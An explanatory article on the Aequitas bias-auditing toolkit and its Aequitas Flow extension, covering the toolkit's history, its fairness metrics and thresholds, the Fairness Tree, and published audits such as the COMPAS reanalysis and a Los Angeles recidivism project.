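# Aequitas and Aequitas Flow: open-source tools for auditing and reducing bias in machine-learning models

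## What Aequitas is and who built it

Aequitas is a free Python toolkit for checking machine-learning models for bias. A user gives it a table that lists, for each person, the model's decision, the actual outcome, and characteristics such as race, sex or age. The toolkit then calculates whether the model's decisions and mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in May 2018. Since January 2024 the package has also included Aequitas Flow, a set of tools for training, correcting and comparing models with fairness in mind, built mainly by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Two unrelated projects are also called Aequitas. One, a 2018 program covered in the survey *How fair are we?* (2024), uses random and directed search to test classifiers for unfairness. The other is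 a European Union research project.

### Scores, labels and errors

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit, describes a project with a large US city. The project aimed to find people who repeatedly return to the criminal justice system and offer them help suited to their circumstances before they came back again. The pilot had room for 150 people. The researchers had ten years of criminal justice records on 1.5 million people. They focused on about 400,000 who had dealt with the system more than once and trained models to predict which of them would return within six months.

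The model gives each person a predicted risk score between 0 and 1. Selecting the 150 people with the highest scores is called top-k selection, where k is 150 and is set by the budget. There is no fixed risk threshold, so whether a person makes the list depends on everyone else's score as well as their own. Saleiro and colleagues consider this common in public policy, where an agency has the staff or money for only a few interventions, and note that a human expert often takes part in the final selection.

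The label records what happened. It is 1 if the person returned within six months and 0 if not. An auditor usually works with past data, for which the labels already exist, and compares them with the model's selection. A false positive is a person the model selected whose label is 0, and a false negative is a person it left out whose label is 1. In the city's project, a false negative is the more serious mistake because someone who was heading back to jail got no help, while a false positive took one of the 150 places but could have done without the help. False positives are the greater worry when the model selects homes for a housing inspection that can end in fines and repair bills.

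A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the auditor uses to sort people into groups. The model may miss a larger share of the women who later return than of the men who do, and a single accuracy figure for the whole list would not show this difference. An auditor can also check for differences by an attribute the model never had access to, such as race, as long as someone has recorded it for the people in the data.

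### The 2018 release and its two intended users

By 2018 researchers had proposed many definitions of fairness, but Pedro Saleiro and colleagues saw few resources for applying them, and bias audits were not yet a standard part of building a model. Rayid Ghani directed the Chicago centre, and Saleiro, a postdoctoral researcher who worked with him, did most of the programming. The *aequitas* record in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the code repository to 13 February 2018 and lists eleven numbered versions that the developers tagged on 8 and 9 May.

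IBM released another toolkit, AI Fairness 360, in the same year as Aequitas. It could both detect and reduce bias, while Aequitas did not offer methods for reducing bias until 2024. Saleiro and colleagues distinguished Aequitas by its guidance for public policy, where the consequences of an intervention determine which errors matter, and by the fact that people who do not program could use it.

That second aim explains why there were three ways to run an audit. The University of Chicago's *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit*, an early readme, has instructions for all of them:

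- The Python library lets a data scientist call the audit functions from their own code.
- The command-line tool produces a report from a data file with a single command, and can also read from a database.
- The web application takes an uploaded file and requires no programming.

The web application accepted only decisions coded as 0 or 1, so users had to apply the cut-off beforehand. The library and the command line could also take raw scores and apply a cut-off, such as the top 300 people or the top 5%. They could also audit several models in one run.

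This division suits the two kinds of user Saleiro and colleagues had in mind. Data scientists would audit internally, comparing the models they had built before choosing one. Policymakers would audit externally before accepting a model for use, and would repeat the audit periodically because a fair model can become less fair over time. Saleiro and colleagues saw the relationship between these two groups as the main obstacle to regular auditing. Data scientists had no established tradition of studying the ethical consequences of biased models, and policymakers had little experience with AI and lacked the technical background to make specific design decisions.

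Before the release, the team asked people from both groups to try the toolkit on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which one fitted their problem, so the team responded with a decision diagram called the Fairness Tree. A contract or a regulation might make an agency run an audit or act on an unfavourable one, but a toolkit cannot. Saleiro and colleagues' claim that auditing on both sides "forces the different actors" to keep fairness in view is therefore too strong.

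The project's 2024 readme, DSSG's *aequitas*, still lists policymakers among the intended users, but its quick-start instructions are all in Python, so it is also less clear today how a policymaker would begin without a programmer's help.

### From Chicago to Carnegie Mellon and Feedzai

Both of the project's leading figures had left Chicago by the end of 2019. Ghani joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that autumn, as Prastien reported in *Rayid Ghani, Pioneer in Applying AI to Social Issues, Joins Carnegie Mellon* (2019), and holds a joint appointment there in computer science and public policy. He had been chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign before turning to data science for public policy. Saleiro went to Feedzai, and PyCon DE's conference biography, *Pedro Saleiro*, describes him as the leader of FATE, the company's new research group on fairness, accountability,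 transparency and ethics in AI.

Development slowed after the move but continued. Ecosyste.ms lists tagged versions from September 2019 and December 2020, and a companion package called aequitas-lite received updates until March 2023. On 30 January 2024, the developers published version 1.0.0, which added Aequitas Flow. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Aequitas Flow* as an extension of "our original bias audit toolkit". Their paper appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and then in volume 25 of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

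The list of authors reflects the change of home. Of the eight people who signed the 2024 paper, five give Feedzai as an affiliation and three the University of Porto, with Sérgio Jesus, the first author, belonging to both. Ghani is the only one from Carnegie Mellon. He and Saleiro are also the only two who signed both the 2018 and the 2024 papers. (Saleiro took his doctorate at Porto, so the Portuguese connection is older than Flow.)

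The code has similar traces. Ecosyste.ms lists a folder named "fairflow" inside the Aequitas repository, and the plotting component in that folder depends on packages that Feedzai wrote to check the style of its own code. In an older count of 722 commits, or saved changes to the code, Saleiro made about 60%, and most of the rest came from the Chicago team. The pattern is different for pull requests, which are proposals to merge a batch of changes. By mid-2025, two accounts, one of them Jesus's, had opened 74 of the 128.

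### Ownership, licence and versions

No single institution controls the whole project. The code repository belongs to the GitHub account of Data Science for Social Good, a group of training programmes that Ghani began at Chicago and that now run at Carnegie Mellon. The installable package is on PyPI, the public index from which Python users download libraries. Its two maintainers there, Jesus and Saleiro, have been able to publish new versions, and both listed Feedzai as their affiliation on the 2024 paper.

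Sources differ slightly on who started Aequitas. *Code*, Feedzai Research's list of its open-source work, includes Aequitas and credits the Data Science for Social Good Foundation with starting it. The early copyright notice and the 2018 paper name the Chicago centre instead, and they are better evidence. Ghani sat on the foundation's board, which may explain the confusion.

That copyright notice was also much more restrictive than the present licence. In April 2019 the University of Chicago allowed free use only for education and non-profit research, and excluded any service that used the program. A consultant who wanted to audit a client's model for a fee would have needed a commercial licence from the university's technology-transfer office. The university also advised users not to rely exclusively on the program for any reason. Yet the same package was tagged as software under the MIT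 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company that read both in 2019 could not have been sure which terms applied.

The package description of version 0.38.1, which the developers tagged in September 2019 and PyPI still has on record, does not include the Chicago notice. The notice's removal alone does not show when the licence changed. The repository now contains an MIT licence file, and commercial use is free.

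The latest confirmed release of Aequitas is 1.0.0, which PyPI's *Aequitas* page still listed as the newest in May 2026. A machine-generated summary of the project from August 2026 mentions a version 1.1.0, which could have been released in the intervening three months. The maintainers uploaded four built packages under 1.0.0, one of them less than a third the size of the others, so two people who both report using 1.0.0 may have installed different files. Anyone who needs to reproduce an audit should record the build as well as the version.

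### Use and upkeep

Aequitas attracted attention early. *Nature* featured it in a news article about "bias detectives", and Saleiro and colleagues reported more than 2,400 sessions from 1,300 users on its web application within months of the release. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has since included Aequitas in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

The Aequitas repository on GitHub had 687 stars, a kind of public bookmark, in October 2024 and 727 in September 2025. Ecosyste.ms recorded 747 in January 2026, along with 123 forks, which are copies other developers made to work on. The two packages were downloaded about 24,000 times a month in 2025, and nearly all of those downloads were of the main package. Automated systems that reinstall a package each time they test software may account for much of the total, so it is a poor guide to the number of users.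 About 50 other repositories list Aequitas as a dependency. These figures don't measure how many audits have been run, or how many policymakers, as opposed to programmers, have run one.

Aequitas has had little recent activity but has not been abandoned. On 11 August 2025 the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated check of how well open-source projects are maintained, gave it 0 out of 10 for maintenance because it found no commits and no activity on reported issues in the previous 90 days. The last push of code before that check was on 13 May, exactly 90 days earlier, so a slightly earlier check could have had a different result. Developers pushed code again on 16 January 2026.

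Other results from the same check are harder to explain by timing. The overall score was 3.3 out of 10, the repository had no security policy, and the Scorecard matched it to 43 known vulnerabilities. The Scorecard also counts flaws in outside software that a project depends on, and the Flow plotting component alone brings in about 1,100 outside packages, so the audit code itself does not necessarily contain 43 errors. The vulnerabilities still matter to an agency that wants to install the toolkit on a machine with confidential records about people. Users may also wait a long time for help. In January 2026, 59 issues were open, and those the developers had closed by mid-2025 had taken about a year and a half on average.

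## How an audit turns predictions into verdicts

Aequitas counts the correct and mistaken decisions in each group and turns the counts into rates. It then divides each rate by the same rate for a reference group and checks whether the ratio falls within a range treated as fair.

### Four counts and six rates

The audit starts from the user's table of labels, scores and sensitive attributes, which should cover everyone the agency considered, including the people the model left out. The Aequitas documentation warns users not to audit on the training data if the audit will help them choose a model, because a model usually looks better on the cases it was trained on.

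Once a cut-off has divided people into selected and unselected, each person falls into one of four categories. Two are the mistakes already described, false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The other two are correct decisions. True positives (TP) are selected people with label 1, and true negatives (TN) are unselected people with label 0.

Suppose a model selects 150 people out of 1,500. Group A, the reference group, has 1,000 members, 100 of whom have label 1. The model selects 75 people from A, and 50 of them have label 1. Group B has 500 members, 100 of whom have label 1. The model also selects 75 people from B, and 45 of them have label 1.

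| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 25 | 50 | 875 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 45 | 30 | 55 | 370 | 500 |

Aequitas derives six main rates from these counts. The last two columns show the ratio of B's rate to A's, and the verdict at the usual threshold of 0.8.

| Rate | Formula | A | B | B ÷ A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted prevalence (PPrev): share of the group that the model selects | (TP + FP) / group size | 7.5% | 15% | 2.0 | fail |
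| Predicted positive rate (PPR): share of all selected people who belong to the group | (TP + FP) / all selected | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | pass |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of people labelled 0 whom the model selects | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.8% | 7.5% | 2.7 | fail |
| False negative rate (FNR): share of people labelled 1 whom the model misses | FN / (FN + TP) | 50% | 55% | 1.1 | pass |
| False discovery rate (FDR): share of selected people whose label is 0 | FP / (FP + TP) | 33.3% | 40% | 1.2 | pass |
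| False omission rate (FOR): share of unselected people whose label is 1 | FN / (FN + TN) | 5.4% | 12.9% | 2.4 | fail |

PPrev and PPR can be calculated without labels. The other four rates measure errors, and they come in pairs that divide the same errors by different totals. For example, B's 30 false positives are 7.5% of its 400 people labelled 0, but 40% of its 75 selected people.

The names can mislead because Saleiro and colleagues use "statistical parity" for equal PPR and "impact parity" for equal PPrev, while most authors use "statistical parity" or "demographic parity" for equal PPrev. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit that began at Microsoft, defines demographic parity as predictions that do not depend on group membership. The example model has statistical parity in Aequitas's sense, yet it is twice as likely to select a member of B as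 a member of A. Aequitas's web report uses two other names, "equal parity" for PPR and "proportional parity" for PPrev.

### Disparity and the fairness threshold

A disparity is a group's rate divided by the reference group's rate. A group passes on a given metric if

τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1/τ

where τ is the fairness threshold. At τ = 0.8 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.25, so B passes three tests and fails three. The upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one, which means that two groups get the same verdict whichever of them is the reference. It also means that a group can fail because the model makes far fewer mistakes about it than about the reference group.

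According to *Understanding Output*, Aequitas' guide to its reports, the web application rates a model as fair overall only if it passes on every metric. Otherwise, it rates the model as unfair, and the report lists the groups affected.

The symbol τ also has two meanings. In the 2018 paper it is 0.8, and the command-line tool's configuration file uses the same number. In the web application it is a tolerance of 20%, and the accepted disparities run from 1 − τ to 1/(1 − τ). A user who entered 0.8 in the web application would accept every disparity from 0.2 to 5, and group B would pass all six tests.

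### Why the tests conflict

The PPR disparity equals the PPrev disparity multiplied by the ratio of the group sizes, here 2.0 × 500/1,000 = 1.0, so both disparities can equal 1 only if the groups are the same size.

This makes PPR a very hard test for small groups. The documentation's sample run uses COMPAS data, records of criminal defendants whom a commercial tool scored for risk of reoffending. The data include 18 Native American defendants, and the reference group is 3,696 African Americans. If the model selected all 18 and only a quarter of the reference group, the PPR disparity would still be 0.02.

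The error rates conflict because prevalence, the share of a group whose label is 1, is 10% in A and 20% in B. A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have label 1 whatever their group. When prevalence differs between two groups, a calibrated score cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR for both. Saleiro and colleagues cite Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) for this result.

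The four counts show why. The number of correct selections is (1 − FNR) times the number of people labelled 1. Multiplying that by FDR/(1 − FDR) gives the number of mistaken selections, and dividing by the number of people labelled 0 gives the false positive rate:

FPR = (people labelled 1 / people labelled 0) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is 100/900 in A and 100/400 in B, which is 2.25 times as large. If FDR and FNR are equal across the groups, B's FPR must be 2.25 times A's. Suppose the model had been right about 50 of the 75 people it selected from B, as it was for A. The FDR and FNR disparities would both be 1.0, but B would still fail on FPR at 2.25 and on FOR at 2.2. Most of the actual FPR disparity of 2.7 therefore comes from prevalence, and the model's poorer choices in B account for the remaining factor of 1.2.

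The conflict disappears if prevalence is equal or if the model never selects anyone wrongly. The theorem also concerns exact equality, whereas τ allows some difference between groups, though not enough to avoid the conflict in this example. With A's decisions unchanged, B passes on FPR only if the model wrongly selects at most 13 of its members, and on FNR only if it correctly selects at least 38. B's FDR is then at most 13/51, or 25.5%, which fails because the minimum is 26.7% (0.8 times A's FDR).

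When groups differ in size and prevalence, an overall verdict on all six metrics is therefore almost certain to be "unfair". The verdict becomes informative once the auditor has decided which errors matter, and the Fairness Tree is meant to guide that decision. Separate cut-offs for each group can equalise a chosen rate, but the equation still constrains the others.

### What the 80% threshold borrows from employment law

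The figure of 0.8 comes from American hiring practice. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the number, only an anecdotal account that it was a compromise between one camp that wanted 70% and another that wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection. The agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer would then have to justify its selection procedure. The rule helped the agencies decide which cases deserved attention when one of them faced up to 80,000 investigations a year.

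The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), computer scientist Manish Raghavan and law professor Pauline Kim review the American case law and conclude that a court can find disparate impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths, and need not find it when the ratio is lower. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Even under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference could count as adverse impact and a larger one might not, depending on sample size.

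Watkins and Chen criticise Aequitas by name, as an earlier version of their paper did (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), for applying the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to metrics other than selection rates. The criticism is sound, because the guidelines behind the 80 percent rule compare how often employers select people from different groups, and they provide no basis for accepting an FDR disparity of 1.2 in a housing inspection programme. Aequitas's documentation nevertheless describes its range as in line with the 80 percent rule for disparate impact.

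The guidelines may not remain in force. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found their framework inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law, and the government's personnel office stopped referring to them from 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

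### How the reference group changes the verdict

The configuration page of the Aequitas documentation offers three ways to choose a reference group:

- The largest group for each attribute, which is the default.
- The group with the lowest value on the metric, which may be a different group for each metric.
- A group the user names, often one that has historically been favoured.

On the COMPAS data, Aequitas by default uses Black defendants as the reference group because they are the most numerous. For the same data, the University of Chicago's early readme uses white defendants instead. The first audit measures how white defendants fare relative to Black defendants, and the second does the reverse.

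With two groups, the verdict is the same whichever group is the reference, but with three it may not be. Suppose the FPR is 4.2% in one group, 5% in another and 6% in a third. If the middle group is the reference, the disparities are 0.84 and 1.2, and both groups pass. If the group with the lowest rate is the reference, the third group fails with a disparity of 1.43.

The lowest-rate option is the strictest of the three because it directly compares the highest rate with the lowest. It is also closer than the default to the 1978 guidelines, which compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. But a tiny group may have the lowest rate by chance, and if that rate is zero, Aequitas cannot divide by it.

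### Small groups and extreme rates

A ratio shows how large a difference is, but not how much evidence there is for it. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown an adverse impact on men instead.

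Group B's pass on FDR is almost as fragile, even though B has 500 members, because FDR depends only on the 75 who were selected. Two more mistakes among those 75 would have raised the disparity from 1.2 to 1.28, which is a fail. A standard 95% confidence interval for the disparity runs from about 0.79 to 1.83, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

Aequitas has some protection against this. The early readme shows an optional significance test at the 5% level, without naming the test, and the plotting functions in the Aequitas programming reference accept a minimum group size. But the verdict formula doesn't account for the amount of data, so an auditor who reads only "fair" or "unfair" can't tell whether a group has 18 members or 3,696.

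*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a test that adjusts to group size. The test checks whether a group's selection rate differs from everyone else's by more than chance. It uses a standard formula for large groups, but if any of the four counts (selected and unselected, inside and outside the group) is below 30, it simulates the range of differences consistent with the data.

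Their calculations also show when a group is too small for the test. If half of all people are unselected, at least nine members of a ten-person group must be unselected before the test detects a disadvantage. If 90% are unselected, as in the example with groups A and B, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if none of them are selected. This is a serious limit for top-k selection, where most people are always unselected.

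Ferrara and colleagues then compared their test with a fixed threshold on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their test never did. On census data, their test flagged a large group's disparity that was statistically significant but too small for the fixed threshold. These experiments measured differences in selection rates, so they do not show how often Aequitas's ratios give the wrong verdict, although the mathematics extends to ratios.

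Significance testing has problems of its own. Raghavan and Kim point out that with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. The COMPAS sample run compares eight groups with their reference groups on six metrics, which makes 48 comparisons. At the 5% level, an auditor should expect two or three significant results even if there are no real disparities. Reporting the size of a disparity together with its uncertainty is better than relying on either test alone.

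Ratios of rates near zero or one can mislead, even with more data. Raghavan and Kim contrast an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratio of Black to white hiring rates is 0.75 at the first employer, which fails, and 0.81 at the second, which passes, although the gap is only 0.5 percentage points at the first and 17 at the second. The second employer's rejection rates are 10% for white and 27% for Black applicants, a ratio of 2.7.

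The same reversal can hide a large disparity in an Aequitas audit. Suppose a programme has so few places that the model finds only 1.5% of the people who need help in one group and 0.1% in another. The false negative rates are 98.5% and 99.9%, so the disparity is 1.01 and the model passes, although people who needed help were 15 times as likely to get it in the first group. Version 1.0.0 also calculates the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. The disparity on that metric is 0.07, so the model clearly fails.

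### What separate audits by race and sex miss

Aequitas checks each sensitive attribute separately. The COMPAS sample run covers six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands, which gives 11 groups. Checking every combination of race, sex and age band would give 36.

A model can pass a separate audit for each attribute, such as race or sex, and still treat a group that combines them badly. For example, if a model selects 10 of 100 Black women, 30 of 100 Black men, 30 of 100 white women and 10 of 100 white men, the selection rate is 20% for each race and each sex. The disparity is then 1.0 for both race and sex, even though Black men are three times as likely to be selected as Black women.

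A user can get around this by adding a column that combines race and sex, which Aequitas will treat like any other attribute. But the groups shrink quickly with each added attribute. Splitting the 18 Native American defendants by sex and age would leave an average of three people in each group, too few for a reliable verdict by any method.

### The user's choices

Aequitas lets the user choose τ, the reference group and the metrics, which is a reasonable reply to many of these objections. Saleiro and colleagues present the 80% rule as only one example of a threshold. The four error rates also account for whether decisions are correct, which Raghavan and Kim criticise selection-rate tests for ignoring.

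This answers the legal objection better than the statistical one. Users can choose a threshold other than 0.8, but no single value of τ suits both a group of 18 and a group of several thousand. Defaults also matter. The documentation's sample command specifies only an input file, so the audit uses the default threshold of 0.8 and the largest groups as references. Watkins and Chen describe a data scientist who could not find a suggested threshold in Fairlearn, looked one up in another toolkit and ended up with 80%.

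An auditor can also choose the metrics, reference groups and threshold after seeing the results. The example model, for instance, passes all six tests at τ = 0.35. Raghavan and Kim describe a related practice in hiring, where developers test a model, remove the data that contribute to a difference and rebuild the model until it passes. An agency that commissions an audit should therefore fix all three choices in advance and ask for the disparities as well as the verdicts.

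### What the audit takes on trust

The early readme describes the label as the "ground truth", but Aequitas cannot check whether it is correct. Suppose the label in the example records whether police arrested someone again, and that 10 of the 45 apparently correct selections in group B were people whom police arrested without good reason. B's real FDR would be 53% instead of 40%, and its disparity would be 1.6. The audit would still report a disparity of 1.2 and a pass. PPrev and PPR would be unaffected, since they do not use labels.

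Labels can also be missing, or change because of the intervention. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, yet an audit of errors needs an outcome for everyone. If a programme keeps someone out of jail, that person's label becomes 0 and the selection looks like a mistake. Saleiro and colleagues recommend periodic audits of models already in use, where this is a particular problem.

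The group data need similar care because someone has to decide who belongs to each group. A category such as "Other", with 377 people in the COMPAS data, may combine people with little in common. Early versions of Aequitas divided numerical attributes such as income into four equal-sized bands, so a disparity could depend on where the boundaries fell. The audit also covers only the people in the table. If an employer's reputation discourages some people from applying, the table has no record of them, even though their absence changes the rates.

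## Choosing a metric, and what published audits found

Trial users could not choose among the metrics, so the Chicago team created the Fairness Tree, a set of questions about the programme. The team designed it with policymakers, who can say whether an intervention will help or hurt people without knowing what a false omission rate is.

### From policy questions to a metric

The user first decides whether the programme should select groups equally or make mistakes about them equally. Equal selection can mean selecting the same number of people from each group, measured by PPR, or the same share of each group, measured by PPrev.

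A user who cares about errors then decides whether the intervention helps or harms the people it reaches. False positives matter most if it harms them, and false negatives if it helps. The answer depends on the use, even for similar software, as two hypothetical examples in *Navigating Fairness in AI Radiology* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) show. When software screens visa applicants' chest X-rays for tuberculosis, a false positive can delay or block a healthy person's immigration. When it screens patients for lung cancer, a false negative delays treatment. In the visa example, the software wrongly flags 4% of healthy applicants overall but 6% of healthy Indian applicants. Among 110,000 Indian applicants, that means about 2,200 more people are wrongly flagged than at the overall rate.

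If the intervention helps people, the user also considers what share of those in need it can reach. For a small programme, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) recommend recall (also called the true positive rate) in *Case Study*. For a larger programme, or whenever the intervention harms people, the user must still choose whose position to consider: everyone in the group, the people who were or were not selected, or the people who should or should not have been.

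The table applies each answer to groups A and B from the previous section.

| What the user wants to equalise | Metric | B ÷ A | Verdict at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number selected from each group | PPR | 1.0 | pass |
| Share of each group selected | PPrev | 2.0 | fail |
| Harm: wrongful selections among everyone in the group | FP / group size | 2.4 | fail |
| Harm: wrongful selections among those selected | FDR | 1.2 | pass |
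| Harm: wrongful selections among those who should not be selected | FPR | 2.7 | fail |
| Help: missed people among everyone in the group | FN / group size | 2.2 | fail |
| Help: missed people among those not selected | FOR | 2.4 | fail |
| Help: missed people among those in need | FNR | 1.1 | pass |
| Help, with few places: people reached among those in need | Recall | 0.9 | pass |

The tree narrows the list of metrics, but the answer to its last question can still change whether a model passes. If selection leads to a fine, the model passes when the user considers the people who were fined and fails when the user considers everyone who did nothing wrong. Both concerns are reasonable, and Rodolfa and colleagues accept that weighing several metrics is often better than relying on one.

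### The COMPAS demonstration

The best-known dispute about a risk score is over which metric to use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Aequitas's tutorial notebook, *Bias and Fairness*, repeats the analysis on the same data. It treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as the outcome.

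Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.4% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The disparity in false positive rate (FPR) is 1.9, which clearly fails. The disparity in false discovery rate (FDR) is 0.906, which passes, so a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Courts use these scores in decisions such as setting bail, where a high score can hurt the defendant. The Fairness Tree therefore recommends metrics based on false positives, but it allows either FPR or FDR. A third metric, false positives divided by group size, has a disparity of about 1.5 and also fails.

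Much of the gap in FPR comes from prevalence, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the equation in the previous section, this difference would produce an FPR disparity of about 1.6 if the other error rates were equal. The disparity is still harmful because the people wrongly rated as risky bear the consequences, and arrest records partly reflect where police patrol.

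The notebook calls the FPR result unfair, but acknowledges the trade-off and leaves the decision to whoever designs the system. It also shows that the FPR disparity rises from 1.9 to 2.1 if Hispanic defendants replace white defendants as the reference group. One sentence wrongly describes COMPAS as balancing false positive rates across groups, when the rates are 44.8% and 23.4%.

### Can a decision tree choose well?

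The AI Verify Foundation adapted the Aequitas tree into three guided questions for its users. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* is a pilot web version of the tree from Carnegie Mellon. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* also uses a "Fairness tree", but only after the user has considered which groups the system might hurt and how.

That earlier step matters because plausible answers can lead to a harmful metric. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) shows this with the Fairness Compass, a similar diagram developed at the insurer AXA and presented in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021). Suppose a bank wants to improve a disadvantaged group's access to credit. It answers that it has a policy of supporting the group and wants proportional representation, and the diagram leads it to equal approval rates. Buijsman cites Liu and colleagues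 (2018), who showed that equal approval rates can leave such a group worse off because more of its members receive loans they cannot repay. Different answers would lead the bank to equal false positive rates, which avoid this harm.

Buijsman's argument applies to the Aequitas tree too. A bank that chose equal selection at the start would never reach the question about help or harm. If it did, neither answer would be quite right, since a loan helps a borrower who can repay it and harms one who cannot. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Buijsman proposes choosing the metric that most affects the worst-off group. This would give the bank a reason for its choice, but it would still need to find out which errors hurt that group most.

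Another option is to add questions. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) has a flowchart based on twelve criteria, including whether the data are biased and whether prevalence is equal across groups. These criteria would catch some problems that the Aequitas questions miss, but a longer flowchart is harder to use for the non-specialists the Aequitas tree was meant to help. *FairCompass* (2023), which builds the Fairness Compass into an auditing tool, warns that users may treat the answer as always correct.

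The wording of a question can also influence the answer, a problem that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls a framing effect. Officials who think of a scheme as support will focus on the people it misses, while someone on the list may worry more about being marked as a likely offender. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge this risk of stigma in their own project.

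### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed 11 practitioners using Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. All had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. They built a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, then spent an hour exploring the toolkits and trying to make the model fairer, explaining their thinking aloud as they worked.

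Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric would mean. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, without considering whether other variables might reveal the same information. Five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better.

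The time limit may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. The results probably apply to Aequitas too, since its COMPAS notebook provides ready-made code that uses white people, men and people aged 25 to 45 as the reference groups. Someone in a hurry could easily keep those groups in a project where they make no sense.

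Richardson and colleagues included Aequitas in an earlier study, for which they interviewed 20 practitioners, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). Deng and colleagues note that those participants reviewed results prepared by the researchers and did not use a toolkit on a task. A direct test of the Fairness Tree would give people the same project with and without the tree and compare the metrics they chose.

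The tree's designers share some of these concerns. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues, including Ghani and Rodolfa, complain that work on bias often amounts to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen metric. In his slides, *Using Data Science to Achieve Fair and Equitable Outcomes*, Ghani argues for making the whole system and its outcomes fair, since bias can come from the world, the data, the model or the actions people take. Rodolfa and colleagues chose their metric through detailed conversations with city officials. This is a good defence of how the designers use the tree, but it is less reassuring about someone who uploads a file to the web application and has nobody to consult.

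### The recidivism audit

Saleiro and colleagues published audits of three models that the Chicago centre had built for public agencies. The first model was for the project to help people who repeatedly return to the criminal justice system. The 2018 paper does not name the city, but its figures match those of Rodolfa and colleagues, who worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. According to Rodolfa and colleagues, staff would prepare a plan of social services for each of the 150 people selected, but use it only if the person had a new case. Because the plan would not take effect before the outcome the model predicted, auditors could keep measuring errors after the launch.

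The researchers built several hundred models from more than 3,000 variables and tested them on later six-month periods. Of the 150 people the selected model chose, 73% returned within six months. The city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had been in the system, achieved 43%, and random selection would have achieved 4.4%. In data the researchers later obtained for the second half of 2017, the model's accuracy was nearly as high, at 69%.

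Saleiro and colleagues audited the model's false omission rate (FOR) because the programme was meant to help people and could reach very few of them. The FOR was 5.6% for African Americans and 4.4% for Hispanic people, or 1.6 and 1.3 times the 3.5% rate for white people. People aged 18 to 25 had twice the FOR of those aged 36 to 55. The model passed the audit for gender.

These disparities are almost useless for judging the model. African Americans made up 33% of the 150 people selected, and the model selected 0.055% of all African Americans in the data, so the data included about 90,000 African Americans. A similar calculation gives about 54,000 white people. Even if all 150 places had gone to African Americans who later returned, the FOR for African Americans would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Whichever 150 people the model had chosen, the disparity between the two groups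 would have stayed between roughly 1.55 and 1.75, so even a perfect model or a random selection would have failed the test.

Rodolfa and colleagues reached the same view in 2020, writing that equal FOR was not a meaningful goal for such a small programme because each group's FOR is very close to its prevalence. They switched to recall, and a different group then appeared worst served. Recall was similar for Black and white people, but Hispanic people were considerably under-represented relative to their need.

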